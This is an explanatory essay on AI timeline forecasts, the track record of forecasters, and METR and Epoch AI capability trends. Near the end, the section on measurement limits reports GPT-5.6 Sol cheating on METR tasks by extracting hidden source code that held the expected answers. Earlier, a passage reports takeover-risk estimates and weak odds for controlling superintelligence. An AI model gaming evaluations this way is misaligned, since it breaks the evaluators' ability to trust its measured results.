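Kokotajlo has moved his forecasts both earlier and later. The first four rows of the table come mainly from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, and the later ones from the group's updates during 2026. The dates are medians, except in the last row.

| Forecast made | Automated coder | Superhuman AI researcher | Top-expert-dominating AI |
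| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 (*AI 2027*) | – | – | 2028 |
| August 2025 | – | – | end of 2029 |
| November 2025 | – | – | 2030 |
| January 2026 | late 2029 | – | December 2030 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | – | about mid-2029 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | about the end of 2028 | – |
| November 2026 | – | likely in 2027 | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

In *AI 2027* (first row), 2027 was the year its authors considered most likely for AGI, but Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. When the group published later dates around the turn of the year, The Guardian, The Independent and the Daily Mirror compared the old most likely year with a date from the new model. They also attributed that date to Kokotajlo, although the website had used Lifland's inputs. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to December 2030, which is still a substantial delay. He explained in November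 2025 that progress had been somewhat slower than in the scenario.

Kokotajlo's dates then moved earlier again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives several reasons, including better results from new models. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time of time horizons from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This second change was a judgement call, and at a four-month doubling time it alone brings the date forward by about six months.

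The rows are also harder to compare because the group changed its stated assumptions in August 2026. Since then, it has forecast what would happen if companies went as fast as technically possible. Its earlier documentation implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns such as government intervention, but the group hadn't thought much about this, and some members had assumed there would be no slowdowns. A law that halted development next year would not make the recent forecasts wrong, but it would make their dates useless as predictions of what will happen.

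### The November 2026 revision

The latest change came after METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4%.

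They responded partly by running the model again and keeping only the simulated futures that matched METR's figure. In those, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. This is a standard way to use new evidence, but it assumes that the model was basically right and an unlikely outcome had occurred. Since the model had given that outcome less than a 4% chance, it is at least as reasonable to suspect the model was wrong. The group looked for faults in it but reached no firm conclusions. They also made simple extrapolations, which gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The latest date was based on employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work.

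Karthik Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings but later decided that people were revising their forecasts too quickly. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that METR studied how AI helps with AI research. Its findings don't show that an AI that excels at AI research could soon become an expert in every other field, which might require data that companies can only collect slowly. People who doubted this before November still have the same reasons to doubt it. Tadepalli also suspects that more computing power for experiments explains part of Anthropic's acceleration.

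Davidson (2026) makes a similar distinction in *Updates from METR report*, treating the findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research but only moderate evidence that an intelligence explosion will follow. Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. In *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he suggests that many people were catching up with evidence they should have acted on months earlier. Nikola Jurkovic suggests a median of early 2028 for superintelligence in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026). He had worked with Lifland on one of the group's earlier forecasting methods, so his agreement with the group isn't fully independent.

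### Patel, Christiano and their critics

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, had argued for about a year and a half that AI's inability to learn on the job limited its usefulness. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

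The main reason is AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023 language models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel thinks AI research hardly needs these abilities. Mathematicians want to understand things, but an AI company mostly wants a training method that works, and it can find one by combining existing ideas and trying them persistently. This is reasonable, but checking ideas may take longer in AI research than in mathematics. A computer can check a proof with little computing power, whereas a training method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, and testing it on the large one takes a great deal of computing power.

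Paul Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board, gives the shortest forecast of this group. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) reports that Christiano sees a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year. In *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, Constantin (2026) reports his estimate of about 10% for an AI takeover next year. The two estimates are compatible. If a takeover requires an AI that powerful, they imply that one would happen in roughly 30% of the cases where such an AI exists. Christiano thinks no current method of controlling superintelligence has better than even odds of working.

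Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median of 2040 for full automation. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI better than any human expert, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil says the main disagreement with both Kokotajlo and Christiano is whether AI could keep improving itself many times over with a fixed stock of chips and roughly fixed real-world data, and considers the evidence for this too weak to justify high confidence. On these numbers, if there is no explosion before 2029, the chance of full automation between then and 2040 is 30 ÷ 80, or a little under 40%. Erdil's median therefore depends heavily on the possibility of an early explosion, even though Erdil thinks one is unlikely. Both debaters agreed that their probabilities were not hugely different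 and that society needs a plan in either case.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, doubts that scaling up language models will ever lead to human-level AI. He argues that learning to predict text doesn't give a system a working knowledge of the physical world, lasting memory or the ability to plan. In 2022 he proposed systems that would learn to predict the consequences of actions, partly by watching video, and in late 2025 he announced that he was leaving Meta to start a company to develop them. The mathematical results of 2026 are evidence against the view that AI built on language models can't reason at length, but they provide little evidence about how well it understands the physical world.

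Kokotajlo's forecast could be right even if LeCun is right about today's methods. It only requires those methods to automate AI research, after which Kokotajlo expects weaknesses such as AI's need for enormous amounts of data to disappear fairly quickly. LeCun himself expected researchers to find the missing methods, so his estimate wasn't especially distant either. In October 2024 he said that human-level AI would take several years, if not a decade.

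## How recent forecasts compare with what happened

Nobody can yet check a forecast that puts human-level AI in 2030 or 2050. But since 2021 forecasters have also predicted AI's test scores, medals, revenue and solutions to famous mathematics problems, and many of those predictions can now be checked. Most forecasters expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Several heads of AI companies made the opposite mistake, and one group of enthusiasts got most of its benchmark forecasts about right.

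### Superforecasters and the first benchmarks

In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, asked professional superforecasters to predict AI's scores on MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions from dozens of academic subjects. The forecasts were much too low, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that forecasters underestimated progress again in Steinhardt's contest for 2023. According to Sarma and colleagues, AI researchers' forecasts had improved by the second year but superforecasters' had not. Steinhardt's own forecasts and those of Metaculus users came closest.

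The 2022 tournament gave a similar result. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions, out of 172, whose outcomes are now known. Participants had given these probabilities to what AI went on to achieve:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
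| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The same people were too hopeful about climate technology, so they did not underestimate technology in general. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Their forecasts for capturing carbon dioxide from the air were more than 30 times too high.

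Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups did no better than a formula that extended the existing trend. Even a formula that assumed no change did as well as they did, largely because many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, but it would have been very inaccurate for AI benchmarks.

### A survey that got the benchmarks right

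Between November 2024 and January 2025, the website AI Digest collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people, mostly readers of its newsletter and its posts on X. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, far earlier than the researchers in Grace's surveys did. Epoch AI compared the group's median forecasts with the results.

| Measure | Level at time of survey | Forecast | Outcome | Miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
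| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; 1 is an expert's reference solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.03 too low |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 7 points too high |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 20 points too low |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 13 points too low |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1 point too low |
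| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Little more than half the outcome |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | About three times too high |

The overall median forecast for FrontierMath was accurate in large part because many forecasters answered after seeing the score jump. Partway through the survey, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 24%. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that this score already exceeded the median of the earlier forecasts, which were for a date still a year away. About a third of the ranked forecasters had answered before the announcement, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

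The revenue forecast was the largest underestimate. Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure, which was too low because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024 instead of December. Epoch AI puts the correct starting figure at about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, which would have given at most $19.2 billion even from that higher base, but revenue grew almost fivefold.

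Forecasters also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave 65% for autonomy and 60% for cybersecurity, and both ratings rose. They gave only 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. Epoch AI scored that rise as having happened too, although Binksmith and colleagues had expected to leave the question unresolved because OpenAI had changed its rating system.

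### Forecasts that AI overtook early

LEAP's panelists were more cautious than AI Digest's readers. In October 2026 Todd, who is on the panel, reviewed 18 months of predictions and found that some of the panel's forecasts for 2030 had gone out of date within months.

| Forecast | Forecasters | Outcome | Miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 75% on FrontierMath in 2030 | Median LEAP expert, 2025 | 94% by September 2026 | Passed over four years early |
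| 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a programming test, in 2030 | Median LEAP expert, late 2025 | At least 33% soon after the survey | Reached almost five years early |
| 80% time horizon of 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 | Median LEAP expert, spring 2026 | 3.1 hours on 8 May 2026 | Almost reached seven months early |
| $90 billion annualised revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $100 billion by July 2026 | Passed five months early |
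| AI solves a major open mathematics problem in about 2054 | Median AI researcher, December 2024 | September 2026 | About 28 years too late |

Some of these misses are less dramatic than they appear in the table. The programming result comes from only 15 problems, so each is worth almost seven percentage points. The new model solved five. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that the four best earlier models had each solved one, but had solved three different problems between them.

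The time-horizon forecast started from a record of 1.5 hours, so reaching 3.4 hours by the end of the year implied doubling about every seven months. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, METR published the 3.1-hour result for a new Anthropic model while the survey was still open. Most of the error may therefore come from an outdated starting point.

An old starting point also complicates the comparison for AI use at work. Todd notes that most forecasters expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the real figure was 5.7%. But LEAP had told its panelists that the share in November 2024 was 2%, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* later gives 4.1% for that month. If these figures are comparable, forecasters expected use to double in about a year and it grew by only two-fifths, so they overestimated the growth even though they underestimated the level.

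The errors in forecasts about mathematics can't be explained that way. AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, with a computer-checked proof, decades before the researchers' median date. According to Todd, it had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. LEAP's experts came closer, with a median forecast of a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or give substantial help, by 2040. Spread evenly, that is only about 6% a year. A quarter of the experts put the chance by 2040 below 30%. One argued that such problems offered little economic reward and needed new theories that AI had no obvious way of inventing. Another thought a solution was "well away" given AI's results on the hardest FrontierMath problems.

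Todd had expected AI to saturate FrontierMath more slowly, and thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. He gave a 7% chance of a solution to a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict the breakthroughs. The AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

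Forecasters also misjudged how quickly AI would improve at forecasting. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute contrasted Nate Silver, who expected AI to take 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, with the economist Tyler Cowen, who expected it to take one or two. By July 2026 the best systems roughly matched superforecasters on the institute's own test, according to its report *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. That summer, ten professional forecasters at Metaculus still outscored a team of the ten best AI systems, but Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found the margin far too small to be statistically significant. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual AI system.

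### Forecasts that came too early

In 2016 Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them within five years. The number of radiologists in the United States rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, from 30,723 to 36,024, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). Another study projects that the supply of radiologists will grow by 25.7% between 2023 and 2055 and that the shortage will continue. *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Hinton has admitted he was wrong about the jobs.

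Hinton had combined a claim about software with career advice. The headcount shows that the advice was bad, but it is only indirect evidence of how well software read scans in 2021. Radiologists do other work too, and employers may want more of them even if software gets very good at one part of the job, so a correct forecast of what AI can do isn't enough to predict employment.

AI Forecast Ledger marks three more predictions by company heads as missed, all with a deadline in 2025. Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would write 90% of code, Elon Musk that it would be smarter than any human, and Sam Altman of OpenAI that AI agents would join the workforce. Amodei's prediction is the easiest to measure, but the result depends on whose code is counted, since an AI company may use AI far more than other employers do. Musk's prediction was the boldest. In August 2026, AI could beat nearly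 everyone at competition mathematics but still couldn't do some things people can, such as organise a wedding.

Todd judges the company leaders more kindly. He says they were only a little too optimistic, and that someone who assumed their six-month predictions would take six to 18 months to come true would have done well. The website counts any missed deadline as a failure, while Todd considers how late the event was. Todd's approach is more useful for judging the pace of progress, but it can be too forgiving, because a prediction can be treated as late indefinitely and never counted as wrong. Musk's prediction was already eleven months overdue at the start of December 2026.

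*AI 2027* is easier to grade because it contains many dates and numbers. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) expresses each result as a speed relative to the scenario, so 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast.

| Measure | *AI 2027* | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
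| OpenAI's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Largest AI company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | about $65 billion |

In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that overall progress had moved at about 65% of the pace *AI 2027* predicted. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have given 75%. The group later raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%, the range that Todd cites when he calls *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts.

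The group graded its own forecasts, and some of the grades depend on its revised opinions. For instance, AI's effect on the speed of research seems to have grown slowly, mainly because the group now thinks AI helped less in early 2025 than it thought then. The group's graph of time horizons also contained an error, and progress ran at 66% of the speed on that graph but 104% of the speed on a corrected one. Some predictions about politics were also wrong, including one that the Chinese government would have merged the country's AI projects by mid-2026. Still, a scenario that many readers considered wild came much closer to what happened than the median researcher's forecast for mathematics did.

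### What a run of revisions means

A forecaster who gives human-level AI a 30% chance of arriving by 2040, but expects to say 40% next year, must already have a reason to believe 40% and should say 40% now. News will move the probability of a fixed event by a fixed date up or down, but a good forecaster expects those changes to average zero.

Rises and falls need not be equally common. The same forecaster might see a three in four chance that next year's news lowers the probability to 20%, and a one in four chance that the news raises it to 60%. The average is still 30%, although most revisions would be downward. This pattern is typical of waiting for a breakthrough, where each quiet year lowers the odds slightly and a rare success raises them a lot.

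Even a big upward revision therefore proves little on its own. Cotra's probability of transformative AI by 2036 rose from 15% to 35% in two years. Sound 15% forecasts can rise to 35% in up to three cases out of seven (15 ÷ 35) before the events would happen more than 15% of the time, so one such rise is hardly suspicious. When LEAP repeated its question about AI's importance in 2040, the share of experts who thought "technology of the century" most likely rose from 38% to 53%, but that is also a single revision.

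A long run of revisions in the same direction is stronger evidence of error than a short one. If upward and downward revisions are equally likely, a forecaster will make five upward revisions in a row by chance only one time in 32. Someone who has done so has probably reacted too little to each piece of news. A hundred forecasters who did the same add little to the evidence, because they all read the same news.

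A forecaster's median year can drift predictably even if the forecaster is unbiased. For example, a forecaster might think there is a 45% chance that human-level AI will arrive between 2028 and 2037, and a 55% chance that it will arrive between 2061 and 2100, with each year within a range equally likely. The median year is then 2064. If an experiment will soon show which range is right, the median will become either 2032 or 2080. Weighted by their chances, these average 2058, so the forecaster should expect the median to move about six years earlier. The chance of arrival by 2050, however, is 45% before the experiment and will still be 45% on average after it.

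If the fast possibility has a 55% chance instead, the median is 2037, and the forecaster should expect it to rise by about 17 years. That change of ten percentage points also moves the median by 27 years. Grace's combined curve similarly mixes respondents who expect human-level AI soon with those who expect it much later, so the 13-year drop in its median between 2022 and 2023 may reflect a modest shift in probabilities. However, the median should move slightly later with each year that passes without human-level AI, so any move earlier has had to overcome that drift.

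Metaculus users and Kokotajlo both moved their dates later in 2025 and earlier in 2026, so they seem to have been responding to the news. The superforecasters' record is better evidence of under-reaction, because they guessed too low in 2021, in the follow-up contest, in the 2022 tournament and on revenue for 2026, even though they could see the earlier results each time.

Todd's account of his errors shows how this can happen. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether a faster trend that had begun in 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also overlooked that, at low scores, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. He says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and then forecast more accurately.

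### From short questions to long ones

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on Grace's 2016 survey, suggested that near-term milestones would provide evidence about which experts were reliable. So far they have provided little. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with people's views on long-term risks. In the AI Digest survey, those who expected HLMI by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later.

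People who gave later dates for HLMI forecast the benchmarks as well as those who gave earlier ones. The respondents' roughly accurate benchmark forecasts therefore don't show that HLMI is on course for 2030, their median year, because the same argument would support the later dates too. The AI Futures Project calls the conclusion that HLMI is on course for 2030 the naive reading.

Forecasters who agree about next year's benchmark scores can still disagree about what those scores imply for human-level AI. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Erdil, who differ largely over how closely benchmarks track progress towards it. METR (2025) asked experts and superforecasters which results would make them expect much faster AI research. AI beating people at RE-Bench's day-long tasks would hardly change their expectations, because many of them already expected it by 2027. Success at month-long,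 open-ended research projects would change them more. Accurate forecasts of RE-Bench scores are therefore weak evidence about when human-level AI will arrive.

Tournament questions also need precise wording, and *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) argues that they don't represent the messiness of real situations. Precise questions favour AI, because tasks that are easy to specify are usually easier to train for and check. A forecaster at Planned Obsolescence (2026), a blog on AI progress, acknowledged this problem after scoring ten predictions made in January. The predictions gave AI an 80% chance of doing each of five tasks by the end of the year, and a 20% chance of doing each of five harder ones. By mid-August, AI had done two of the easier tasks, beating a Pokémon game and solving the hardest Olympiad problem. It could probably make a simple story game, but had not clearly organised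 a child's birthday party. Among the harder tasks, it had arguably done publishable mathematics but was far from being able to organise a wedding.

The forecaster concluded that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than predicted. But the original probabilities implied that AI would succeed at four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by December. By August it had succeeded at three of the easier tasks and perhaps one of the harder ones, which is close to those numbers, so the forecasts may prove well calibrated.

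Selection can distort a collection of forecasts in either direction. AI Forecast Ledger records the "loudest" predictions, which are likely to be the boldest, and only one of its five settled forecasts came true. Eliezer Yudkowsky made that forecast in a bet with Paul Christiano, predicting that AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025. Forecasts with distant dates have the opposite problem, because events in 2026 can prove a forecast of 2054 too late, but nothing can prove it too early until 2054 has passed.

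The fairest tests of forecasts are questions written in advance, with a near deadline and an answer that could turn out higher or lower than predicted. The AI Digest survey comes closest, and its errors on benchmarks were mixed. LEAP's forecasts for 2030 have been only partly scored. Its median expert expected that by 2030 AI would help with 18% of US work hours and use 7% of US electricity, and that driverless cars would provide 20% of ride-hailing trips. These forecasts could all prove too high, but that won't be known until 2030, whereas AI had already passed the FrontierMath forecast in 2026.

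## Measured trends in what AI can do

A single benchmark is a poor record of long-term progress. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. Once the best models score close to 100%, the scores can't show whether a newer model is better. METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index can track progress for longer, and both show faster progress since 2024.

### How METR measures a time horizon

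Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, began with 170 tasks in programming, machine learning and research. One of these tasks, picking out a certain kind of program from four file names, takes a person three seconds. Working out from examples how to convert data files and writing a script to do it takes 56 minutes, and making a financial program run 30 times faster takes eight hours.

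Professionals with an average of about five years' experience made more than 800 timed attempts at the tasks. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks that had no usable times.

AI agents then tried each task about eight times, and software marked each attempt as a success or a failure. Longer tasks had lower success rates. For each AI, Kwa and colleagues fitted an S-shaped logistic curve, which can be written as:

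chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the length of the task, and *h* and β are fitted to the AI's results. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50% whatever β is, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve reaches 80%, which is *h* ÷ 4^(1/β).

In the 2025 results, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. A fivefold gap corresponds to a β of about 0.86. At that β, an AI with a 50% horizon of five hours has an 80% chance of completing a one-hour task, a 36% chance for a ten-hour task and a 12% chance for a fifty-hour task. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a reanalysis of METR's data, treats the whole curve of success rate against task length as a more complete summary than the 50% point. It also finds that a different statistical model predicts the successes better than METR's.

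A five-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents usually finish several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Success rates also vary among tasks near the horizon, rather than all being close to 50%. GPT-5, whose horizon was a little over two hours, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

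### From two seconds to twelve hours

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019 (207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240). The 80% horizon doubled at almost the same rate. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that, at this pace, AI reaches 80% reliability on tasks of a given length about 14 months after it reaches 50%.

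The newest model in the 2025 paper, OpenAI's o3, was well above the seven-month trend. For models released from 2024 onwards, the doubling time appeared to be closer to four months, but Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in this figure because it was based on only seven models.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) increased the number of tasks to 228. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because their descriptions were confusing, their scoring had errors or an AI could easily cheat on them. It then remeasured 14 models.

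| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, version 1.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

(The figures since 2019 match partly because METR reused its old results for models from before 2023.)

Both of METR's task sets show a faster trend since 2024, but how much faster depends on the set. The new set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the line between them steeper even though the models had not changed. A doubling time of "about four months" is therefore a fair summary, and 89 days is too precise.

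| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0–8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | – |

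METR first estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 14.5 hours, but in March it corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the corrected doubling time for time horizons since 2023 is about 129 days, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158 days.

### Where the measurements give out

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that any figure above 16 hours is unreliable with the current tasks, because too few of them are long tasks that the best models fail. Version 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, twice as many as before, but METR timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest. In a progress report, METR (2026) described even this larger set as nearly saturated.

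Cheating makes the longest time horizons even harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Counting the cheating attempts as failures gives a horizon of 11.3 hours, while counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. Excluding them gives 71 hours, with a 95% interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Metavert reports that reviewers also judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate.

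Kwa and colleagues partly answer doubts about the tasks. If the set happens to contain tasks that are unusually easy for AI, every model's horizon comes out too long, so the trend is more reliable than any one model's figure. Even if all the horizons were ten times too long, correcting them would shift the trend by only 3.3 doublings, or about 13 months at a four-month doubling time. This defence works for errors that affect all models alike, but badly timed long tasks and undetected cheating mostly affect the newest models and could distort the recent trend.

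### From three hours to a working month

Kwa and colleagues chose one month of work, or 167 hours, as a milestone because new employees start to be useful after about that long. An AI that could handle month-long tasks might be able to learn the background knowledge a job requires.

In May 2026, METR published an 80% horizon of about three hours. Reaching 167 hours from there would take about 5.8 doublings, or log₂(167 ÷ 3). If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, *n* doublings take 40 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months.

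| Starting from 3 hours | Doublings | Every 7 months | Every 4 months | From 4 months, each 10% shorter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One working month (167 hours) | 5.8 | 41 months | 23 months | 18 months |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 9.4 | 66 months | 38 months | 25 months |

Counting from May 2026, AI would be able to do tasks that take a person a working month by October 2029 if the length of task it can do doubles every seven months, by April 2028 if it doubles every four months, and by November 2027 if the doubling time continues to shorten from four months. The faster doubling time brings the date forward by 18 months, and continued shortening by only another five. For tasks that take a working year, continued shortening brings the date forward by more than twice as much.

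The projected date also depends on the success rate chosen. Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, so reaching 167 hours would take only 3.8 more doublings. At four months per doubling, that would take about 15 months, until May 2027. Kwa and colleagues made the same kind of extrapolation for the 50% horizon in 2025. Their central estimate was mid-2029, or around 2027 if the faster trend continued.

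These are dates for well-defined software tasks, so even an accurate extrapolation wouldn't be a forecast of human-level AI.

### One scale for many benchmarks

Developers rarely test an old AI model and a new one on the same benchmarks, because the old model would fail the new tests and the new model would get nearly everything right on the old ones. Epoch AI's index, based on the paper *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), links the two models through the models in between.

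The method gives each model an ability, and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. A model's expected score depends on how far its ability is above or below the benchmark's difficulty:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

Suppose an easy benchmark and a hard one both have a slope of 0.2, and a model scores 88% on the easy one and 12% on the hard one. By the formula, the model's ability is 10 points above the easy benchmark's difficulty and 10 points below the hard one's, so the benchmarks are 20 points apart. An old model that scores 50% on the easy benchmark is therefore 20 points below a new model that scores 50% on the hard one, although the two never took the same test. Epoch AI fits all the models and dozens of benchmarks together in this way, and requires at least four scores for each model.

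The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and intends a 10-point gain to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. When it launched the index, about 5 points corresponded to one doubling of METR's time horizon. A straight-line rise in the index therefore corresponds to roughly exponential growth in the time horizon, and a steeper rise to a shorter doubling time.

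### Testing for a break in 2024

To test whether progress had sped up, Epoch AI looked at the 17 models that had set a new record on the index, out of 149 released between December 2021 and December 2025. It fitted one straight line to the records, then two lines joined at a break, trying 5,000 possible dates for the break. The best fit had a break on 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year afterwards.

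Two joined lines always fit at least as well as one because they are more flexible. Epoch AI therefore compared the fits using AIC and BIC, two standard scores that penalise the extra flexibility, where lower is better. Adding the break lowered AIC from 48.8 to 43.6 and BIC from 50.4 to 47.0. In 2,000 random resamples of the records, the broken line scored better about 90% of the time on AIC and 80% on BIC. This is good evidence of a speed-up, but its size is uncertain, with a 90% range of 1.3 to 3.1 times the earlier rate.

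The date of the break is also uncertain, with a 90% range from March 2023 to August 2024. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, in September 2024, just after that range. They could still have caused the break, because the test required the trend lines before and after it to meet, so a sudden jump in September would have shifted the estimated date earlier.

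The first test also left open whether progress had changed pace once or was speeding up continuously. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to early data and checked how well each predicted the following six months. It used four measures: Epoch's own index, METR's time horizon, a combined mathematics index and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems. Progress had sped up on the first three, and the best predictions for those came from separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Some curves that bend steadily upwards did almost as well, so the report doesn't rule out continuous acceleration.

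More recent data suggest that the pace of progress changed only once. In spring 2026, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* considered whether Anthropic's Mythos had risen above even the faster trend. By September, Epoch AI could fit a straight line to the records since the first reasoning models, rising 14 points a year, compared with 6 for other models. The latest record in those data was 162.5, set by Claude Fable 5 in June. By mid-August the line had reached 164.5 and no new model had beaten the record, though a two-point gap is within the normal scatter.

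At 5 points per doubling, a gain of 8.3 points a year corresponds to a doubling time of about seven months, and 15.5 points a year to about four months. Both are very close to METR's own figures. The agreement is reassuring, but the conversion rate came from comparing the two measures, and both draw heavily on programming.

| Data | Kind of acceleration they support |
| --- | --- |
| METR, 2019 to early 2025 | Larger gains each year at a roughly constant doubling time |
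| METR, since 2023 | A shorter doubling time |
| Epoch AI's index, 2021 to 2025 | A higher growth rate after a break in 2024 |
| Epoch AI's index, September 2024 to August 2026 | No further rise in the growth rate |
| WeirdML | No acceleration |

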